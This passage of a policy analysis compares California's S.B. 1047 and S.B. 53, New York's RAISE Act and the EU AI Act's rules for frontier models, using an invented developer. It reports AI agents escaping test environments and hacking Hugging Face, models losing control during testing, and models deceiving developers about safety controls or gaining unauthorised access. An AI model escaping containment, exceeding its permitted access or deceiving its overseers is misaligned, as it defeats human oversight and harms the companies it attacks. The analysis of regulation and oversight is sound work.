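In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones, although the strongest models with downloadable weights are Chinese. Chinese developers got that close under compulsory pre-release tests, so a review of about two months is evidently compatible with rapid progress. Nobody can tell from this comparison how much faster they would have moved without the tests, because they also had state support and fewer advanced chips. But because the American lead is only months, long waits are risky. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against a law that delays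 training or holds back finished models for half a year than against disclosure, security standards or audits that run while the company keeps working.

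## California's vetoed safety bill and the disclosure laws that followed

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill that combined binding safety duties, yearly audits and legal liability for developers of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a much narrower law, S.B. 53, which requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them but assigns no outsider to check that they do. New York then enacted a similar law.

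### What S.B. 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the vetoed bill, S.B. 1047, in February 2024, and both houses passed the final text in late August. That text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year.

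The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted too. Harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

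Before training a model, Larkfield, the invented developer, would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut down the training and every copy it controlled. It would also have had to write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed it. Before releasing the model, Larkfield would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and the company would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

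From January 2026 Larkfield would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the report. The auditor would have checked compliance with all of these duties, including the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm. This would have brought the audit close to an adequacy assessment, because Larkfield could have followed its protocol perfectly and still failed if the protocol was careless. But the state's binding rules for auditors weren't due until January 2027, so for the first year auditors would have had little more than unspecified "best practices" for judging reasonable care.

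The attorney general could have sued over any violation. If the violation caused injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for a later one. A developer that skipped its audit without causing such harm or threat would probably have faced a court order but not this fine.

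### Cost, small companies and threats to leave

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also opposed it, an unusual intervention in a state matter.

Critics often objected that the bill would make AI more expensive to develop and discourage people from developing it. The direct costs were small compared with the cost of the models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a yearly audit would have cost at most 0.6% of what it cost to train the cheapest model the bill covered. Legal uncertainty was a bigger problem. Nobody had established what reasonable care meant for a frontier model, so a cautious company might have delayed or dropped a useful product because its lawyers couldn't rule out a lawsuit.

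Supporters replied that negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly let the state act before anyone got hurt. The standard was familiar, as they said, but the attorney general could have sued without an injured victim, so developers would have had to defend their judgment in court more often.

The bill would have had little direct effect on small companies. A startup could have built on someone else's covered model without taking on a developer's duties, as long as its fine-tuning stayed below the bill's thresholds. The bill might still have hurt startups indirectly by making large developers less willing to share their models.

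Some opponents warned that AI companies would leave California. Moving would not have helped them much, because the bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where the company was based, and few companies would give up Californian customers. A company that trained its models elsewhere might have challenged the state's authority over that training, but it would have had to win in court. OpenAI still had its headquarters in San Francisco after most of a year under S.B. 53, but that law is much less demanding than S.B. 1047, so this is only weak evidence that companies would have stayed under the earlier bill.

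### Open-weight models

In its final text, the vetoed bill required a developer to shut down only the copies of a model that it controlled. According to FPF's *California's SB 53*, an explainer from a privacy think tank, critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. The critics were right that a developer cannot shut down those copies, but the final text did not require it to.

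Other parts of the bill would have caused more difficulty. Larkfield's protocol had to explain how its tests dealt with changes other people might make to the model, and the bill expressly included the removal of safeguards. Suppose Larkfield's model refuses to help with biological weapons, but a skilled user with the weights can remove the refusals in an afternoon. If Larkfield offers the model only through its own servers, it can rely on the refusals and ban users who try to get around them. If it publishes the weights, it has to consider how dangerous the model is without any refusals, and it can't take the model back if it misjudges the danger. The bill might therefore have allowed Larkfield to sell access to a model but not to publish its weights.

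Opponents saw this as a serious loss. Open weights let universities and startups study and adapt models without asking permission, and they reduce the power of a few large companies. Supporters thought developers should take the most care with a release that nobody could reverse.

In 2024 the dispute was mainly about future models. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model Meta released that summer, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's threshold. Later open-weight models would eventually have crossed it, and some would have been hard to defend as safe without their safeguards. The objection is stronger now, because users who lost American open-weight models could switch to the leading Chinese ones.

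### Regulating uses instead of models

Many opponents wanted the state to regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. A general-purpose model can summarise a legal contract or help plan a cyberattack, and its developer can't foresee every use. A hospital that uses a model to diagnose patients understands the danger of a wrong diagnosis better than the company that trained it. Regulating uses makes sense for risks like these. New York City's audit law for hiring software does this by placing duties on employers.

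Rules about how people use AI work badly against criminals, because someone planning an attack will ignore them. The developer is better placed to prevent the attack, since it can test the model, monitor accounts and protect the weights.

No outside user was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. A law that regulated only how customers used AI would not have covered the attack. The case for regulating developers is therefore strongest for misuse by criminals and accidents inside the company, which were the bill's main concerns.

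### Whether the risks were speculative

Critics in 2024 accused the bill's supporters of legislating against science-fiction risks. They were right that the models of the time had not caused anything like critical harm.

The evidence has changed since then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead author, describes once-hypothetical risks as serious and documented, citing models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents directly support the bill's concern about cyberattacks and models acting on their own. They are weaker evidence about biological weapons, and the known damage is still far below $500 million.

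The Carnegie report calls the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. S.B. 1047 would have carried more risk of locking in bad rules, but it would also have produced audits and incident reports from 2026, which could have helped determine how dangerous the models were.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

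Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. FPF quotes his call for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

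The two objections imply opposite changes. If small models can be just as dangerous, a law should cover more models, whereas a law limited to high-risk settings would cover fewer. Newsom signed S.B. 53 a year later, although it made neither change. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies regardless of how a model is used. It differs from S.B. 1047 mainly in how much it requires of developers.

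### Liability and insurance as alternatives to audits

A state could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of auditing them. In principle this has a big advantage, because officials don't need to know which precautions work. Larkfield knows its own models best, and if it has to pay for accidents, it will look for the cheapest way to prevent them.

This fails when the harm is more than the company can pay for. Suppose Larkfield has $5 billion in assets, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but Larkfield's own expected loss is only $5 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Suppose also that a precaution costing $10 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $50 million of expected damage to everyone else but save Larkfield only $2.5 million, so a company that cared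 only about its own money would not buy it.

Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. If the law made Larkfield insure itself against damage beyond its assets, the insurer would have a reason to inspect the company and charge it less for being careful. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. They would probably charge a very high price, refuse to insure Larkfield or cap what they would pay. With a cap of $1 billion, the insurer would have no financial reason to care whether an accident caused $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. The insurer would also need experts to examine Larkfield's models and records, so insurance for frontier AI would depend on the same scarce auditors.

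Victims may also be unable to prove who was responsible. Suppose criminals shut down a chain of hospitals with the help of three AI models, including Larkfield's and one they had downloaded. The hospitals would have to show that Larkfield's model made a difference and that Larkfield had been careless. Larkfield might have records of what the criminals asked its model, but nobody would have records of what they asked the downloaded one.

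S.B. 1047 would have strengthened liability as well as required audits. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that a model's actions could be traced back to it. The bill would also have voided contracts that shifted liability onto customers and let courts disregard corporate structures designed to avoid paying. These measures would have helped victims identify the right defendant and collect from it, but a company worth $5 billion still could not have paid for $100 billion of damage.

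Courts are now testing how far ordinary liability law applies to AI. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts in the state's complaint, including negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and reports that Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. The product liability counts could matter most, because if a court treats ChatGPT as a product, people it harms may be able to win by showing that it was defective, without proving that OpenAI was careless.

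Liability works best for harms that happen fairly often, have a clear cause and are small enough for the company to pay for. A catastrophe may have none of these features. Liability and audits also support each other, since an auditor's report can help a court decide whether a developer took reasonable care.

### From audits to disclosure

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, did not endorse any bill but took "trust but verify" as its principle. According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the experts found that the evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their March draft.

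Wiener used their recommendations in S.B. 53. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025. In September the Assembly passed the final version by 59 to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

| | S.B. 1047 (vetoed) | S.B. 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must reflect reasonable care against critical harm | Developer decides what to promise on required subjects, then must keep its promises |
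| Ability to shut down models | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No general prohibition |
| Independent audit | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Largest fine for a developer | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

S.B. 53 also protects employees who report serious risks and requires developers to disclose certain cases in which a model deceives them about its safety controls. Wiener's office stresses that the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as requiring disclosure rather than restricting what models can do.

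An earlier version of S.B. 53 would have required each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety protocol, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The attorney general would have received the results. This was weaker than S.B. 1047, because the auditor would not have judged whether the protocol was good enough. The legislature still removed the requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

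Audit clauses also disappeared from California bills on companion chatbots and on AI in health care. By July 2026 the state had not enacted an audit requirement for any kind of AI. The committee found a possible explanation in a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposing a separate bill on AI auditors. The groups called the supply of auditors "virtually non-existent" and wanted professional standards, certification and penalties for misconduct before anyone relied on audits.

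The trade groups were right that the profession was small and had no agreed standards. But few people will train as auditors of frontier AI, and few investors will fund audit firms, if no law or customer requires audits. A legislature can address this by passing the requirement early and delaying its start. S.B. 1047 would have allowed about fifteen months between the governor's decision and the first audits. That was probably too short for the broad judgments the bill required, but it would have been more realistic for the narrower audits in the draft of S.B. 53.

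New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar path. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the state passed an audit requirement, but that it "was quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 resembles S.B. 53 but gives developers less time, 72 hours, to report a safety incident. In 2026, Illinois enacted a requirement for yearly audits of developers' safety plans.

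### Disputes over OpenAI's promises

The first public dispute over compliance with S.B. 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026).

A later dispute shows the law's strengths and weaknesses more clearly. In May, OpenAI published the framework that S.B. 53 requires, describing how it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.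 The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged at least three violations.

OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older company policy, the Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explained how its practices met the law's requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

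The public can see that the tiers are missing from OpenAI's publications, but not whether the company assigned them internally. A compliance auditor could ask for the assessments and report whether they existed. Someone would still have to decide whether the framework had promised to publish them, but the factual part of the dispute would be settled. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned before the law took effect that the law offered no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

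Without the law, OpenAI could have legally ignored its own framework, and the Midas Project would have had much less to compare the releases with. But the law exposes developers to fines only if their promises are specific. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider loss of control as appropriate", accusing it of a violation would have been hard. The fines are also small for a company of OpenAI's size, at most $3 million for three violations.

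### The attack that nobody had to report

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. California officials concluded that it fell below the threshold for a report under S.B. 53, according to Pho. Under the statute, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and this attack injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is also reportable, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

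Wiener thinks Newsom was wrong to choose the narrower law. S.B. 1047's reporting rules would probably have been better. They would have covered models acting without a user's request and critical failures of a company's controls, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether an incident met that condition, but a lack of injuries would not have exempted it from reporting.

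It is less clear that S.B. 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its ban on using a dangerous model exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was testing its models at the time. The company would still have had a general duty to take reasonable care, and an auditor might have noticed that the test environment was weak. But the first yearly audit could easily have missed that weakness or come too late.

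Without a report under S.B. 53, the state had to investigate using its general powers. By late September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than S.B. 53. Bonta wants a court to fine the company and make it change its practices, according to Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

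The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In August, OpenAI had announced stricter isolation, less internet access and more monitoring for its models. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

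Subpoenas have not given the state complete information either. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI supplied mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for some of the redactions, but a regulator that learns about an incident from the news and then has to fight for the records will be slow to find out whether it could happen again. A yearly auditor with a legal right to the records would at least have some earlier knowledge to work from.

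### What a year of disclosure achieved

The Carnegie report still considers S.B. 53 the right first step. It says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy by having companies design and disclose their own precautions and public bodies verify what they disclose. It adds that the law has already inspired others in New York and Illinois. But the report calls for California to strengthen independent assessment, make sure the government is told enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

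The writers are not entirely neutral. Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that recommended this approach and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Their support for the law is therefore weaker evidence than the gaps they list, and the gaps in assessment and reporting match what happened in 2026.

Requiring more documents will not fill these gaps if nobody examines the documents. Large developers must file summaries of their internal risk assessments every quarter, even when nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that unless officials analyse these summaries, companies could meet the requirement without teaching the state anything about the risks.

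By the autumn, some who had resisted stricter rules were asking for them. In August OpenAI called on California to amend S.B. 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules in response to the incidents with rogue agents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

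## The European Union's binding rules for general-purpose models

California had to sue OpenAI under older, general laws because the attack on Hugging Face fell outside S.B. 53's reporting rules. The European Union has stronger tools under its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, keep a model off the market and fine its developer.

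### Four duties and a code for meeting them

The Act's heaviest duties fall on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which usually means models trained with more than 10^25 operations. They apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. *Article 55* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the company to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The company must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattacks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

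The article does not set a limit on acceptable risk or a method for measuring it. It lets companies rely on a code of practice until official technical standards exist. Independent experts led the drafting of that code, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

If Larkfield, the invented developer, signs the Code, it must write a safety framework that divides each main risk into tiers, describes the safeguards each tier requires, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

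Before the release, Larkfield also has to complete a full risk assessment. It lists the ways its model could cause large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and writes scenarios for each. It then tests the model, estimates the risk and compares the result with the criteria in its framework. If the risk is unacceptable, Larkfield must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Lighter tests continue throughout the model's life.

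At least once a year, Larkfield must review whether it has followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Auditors would examine the same questions in a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment, but here the company answers them itself. It also chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, although it must justify them to the AI Office.

### Who signed and who refused

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission's list, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, includes Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first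 signatories.

Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it still has all four legal duties and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that it meets them. Samwald and colleagues specify that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But signatories get a clearer idea of what the AI Office expects, and the Commission must take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

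### When an outsider has to test the model

The Act does not require third-party evaluation, as CSIS notes, but the Code does. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* describes a first draft that called for independent experts, such as the AI Office and suitable third parties, to test models before deployment. Industry groups replied that the Act allowed companies to do the testing themselves, and wanted outside testing to be voluntary. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) argued that assessment should be compulsory unless a company could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks.

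The final Code kept the requirement, with two exceptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess each model for systemic risk unless it is comparably safe to a proven model, or the company cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. These evaluations are in addition to the company's own tests.

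Larkfield might use the exception for comparably safe models to avoid outside testing of its fourth model, but it couldn't just call the model a minor update. The comparison must be with a model already shown to comply with the Code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry, and similar benchmark scores are part of the evidence. But Larkfield makes the comparison first, and the AI Office might not look at it until after the release. The benchmarks could also miss an important difference if they don't test the ability that changed.

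The exception for cases where no evaluator is available addresses a real shortage. Without it, a fully booked evaluator could hold up a release for months. But the exception also gives Larkfield a reason to start looking late or offer evaluators unattractive terms. It will stay narrow only if the AI Office asks for evidence of the search.

Evaluators who get the job should have much better access than most had in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, this includes a model's internal activity, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safety restrictions. The Code asks them only to evaluate the model. It leaves it to Larkfield's yearly review and the AI Office to check whether the company followed its framework.

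### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The AI Office's powers come from several parts of the Act. In the European Commission's edition, *Article 92* covers evaluations, *Article 93* covers measures such as withdrawing a model, and *Article 101* covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedures and provides for emergency action.

| Power | What it allows | Main limits |
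|---|---|---|
| Request information | Obtain documents and answers from a developer | The request must serve the Commission's supervision of the Act |
| Evaluate a model | Test it directly or appoint independent experts | The developer's information must be insufficient, or the AI Office must be investigating a systemic risk |
| Request measures | Have the developer add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Safeguards against a systemic risk require an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern |
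| Order interim measures | Keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin | There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement |
| Impose a fine | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have a chance to respond |

The Commission has an unusually broad right to evaluate models. It can ask for a model's weights, source code and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. METR worried that it might lose future access if it criticised a developer, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access.

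The company does not choose the experts either. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers from at least the previous year. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which keeps more specialists available but leaves room for conflicts of interest.

The fines are large enough to matter. The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. S.B. 53, by contrast, caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine, though the court can also increase it.

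Larkfield does not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, so these rules are not a licensing system. The AI Office has to find a problem and then act on it. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fall short. Private talks may fix a weak test faster than a legal dispute would, but the public can't tell whether the AI Office was firm or just accepted the company's explanation.

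### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, McNeil reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). It can also draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists, whom the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate a model.

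As a rough comparison, METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question. Forty people each working 44 weeks on nothing else could complete about 65 such assessments in a year. Epoch AI's count implies that about eighteen models were above the European threshold in May 2026, so the safety unit could examine each of them three or four times a year, one question at a time.

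In practice it could do far fewer, because the same people also have to read frameworks and risk reports, follow up incidents, talk to developers and build legal cases. They also need a wide range of skills, since a team of cybersecurity specialists can't replace someone who knows whether a model's advice would help a person grow a dangerous virus.

Money for outside help is limited too. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This is separate from the office's staff costs, and contractors can build tests that work on many models. But a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the money would not pay for yearly audits of every major developer for long.

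The AI Office therefore looks able to carry out a few serious investigations at once, but not to check every claim in every company's reports, so it depends on tips to choose its investigations well. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two channels the Commission has opened, a confidential one for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These channels reach insiders, who know far more about violations than the job applicants New York City relied on.

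### How late standards delayed the high-risk rules

The AI Act's separate requirements for "high-risk" systems show what can go wrong when a law takes effect before its technical details are ready. These systems include software that sorts job applicants or helps a doctor make a diagnosis. Suppliers must control the quality of their training data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system suitably accurate and robust.

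"Suitably accurate" means little without a way to measure it. The EU usually provides one through harmonised standards, technical documents written by its recognised standards organisations at the Commission's request. Suppliers don't have to follow these standards, but those that do are presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standards cover unless the authorities show otherwise.

Some products also need a certificate from an outside assessor, known as a notified body. National authorities check that these assessors are competent and independent before they start work. The AI Act requires them mainly for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, and for certain biometric systems. Most other suppliers of high-risk systems assess their own systems. A company that sells hiring software in Europe can therefore approve its own product, whereas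 New York City requires an independent auditor.

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their committees work by consensus among national delegations, with rounds of public comment, and many of the experts are volunteers from industry. The subject was also unusually hard, because engineers have much less experience specifying when software protects fundamental rights well enough than specifying how much pressure a boiler must withstand.

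Because the standards were late, suppliers could not design products to meet them, and assessors had no settled basis for judging those products. Some countries were also late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission reported that consultations throughout 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges", and proposed changing the law.

The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026, weeks before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

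Opponents of binding rules can reasonably cite the postponement as evidence that governments promise more than they can deliver. It also disadvantaged companies that had prepared on time, since they spent money that slower rivals could put off spending. If companies expect another postponement, they will have less reason to prepare for the new dates.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although the Code was also late. It missed its legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and appeared only 23 days before the duties applied. A small group of experts wrote the Code after consulting companies and others, so they did not need every national delegation to agree. They could also build on companies' existing safety frameworks, and the rules covered far fewer companies. The trade-off for this speed is that the Code largely leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, which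 is the hardest decision.

A law that requires audits of frontier developers could call for a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment. A compliance audit can start without a technical standard, because the auditor checks whether the developer has kept its own promises. An adequacy assessment would need a standard much like the ones CEN and CENELEC could not finish in time.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

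The AI Office's first major cases concern the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the recipients but said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. So the requests may be partly a general check on the industry. The European Commission says that on 9 October it also called a special meeting of its scientific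 panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found either company in breach of the Act.

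It may have trouble doing so, because the incidents happened during testing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes an exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. Some lawyers conclude that the AI Office has no authority over what happened in the two companies' test environments.

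The Commission could point out that Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, which would make little sense if development were entirely exempt. It could also point out that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached real companies. But nobody had planned a real-world test, and a court might decide that an accidental escape does not count as one.

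Whether the rules apply also depends on how the companies were using the models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a developer can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. The rules could therefore cover a model that a company's staff already used for everyday work in Europe, but the case is weaker for an experimental model that ran only in tests in California.

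The Commission's case is strongest where the agents ran on a model the company had already released, because the exemption covers only activity before release. The lawyers' reading fits the exemption's wording better for OpenAI's experimental models. The Commission might still argue that the escapes exposed weaknesses in the framework OpenAI uses for its released models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

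The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the Commission's guidelines on the Act are not binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question. If the companies win, the EU's rules would have much the same gap for unreleased models as China's, and legislators could close it only by amending the Act again. The gap matters more as companies give experimental agents more freedom.

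Even so, the AI Office got further in two months than it would have under a purely voluntary system. It could reject the first set of documents and demand better ones, and a company can be fined just for sending incomplete or misleading answers. But legal powers do not guarantee useful answers, as California found when it subpoenaed OpenAI.

### Cost, vagueness and delayed products

The best-known official cost estimates date from 2021 and concern high-risk systems. For a system worth about €170,000, the Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of about 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission also estimated that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A company with ten employees can't spread that cost over many products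 as a large supplier can.

These figures predate the duties on general-purpose models, whose developers have much bigger budgets. An outside audit is a small expense for them, but the Code's frameworks, scenarios, reports and monitoring also add staff costs that are harder to estimate. The Code allows simpler compliance for small and medium-sized companies where appropriate.

Soder and Oueslati argue that outside assessment would save money for European startups that build on large American models. These startups usually have to accept the developer's terms and can't demand proof of safety the way a carmaker can from its suppliers. One independent assessment of a model could spare hundreds of them from checking it themselves. This is plausible, but the Code only partly provides that benefit. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that companies have to publish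 summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but a summary may not tell a startup whether the model is reliable enough for its product.

They also point out that European law requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. This helps answer the claim that outside assessment is alien to European industry. It is weaker evidence that assessing AI this way is feasible, because boiler assessors have settled standards to apply. The delay to the high-risk rules shows how much depends on having such standards.

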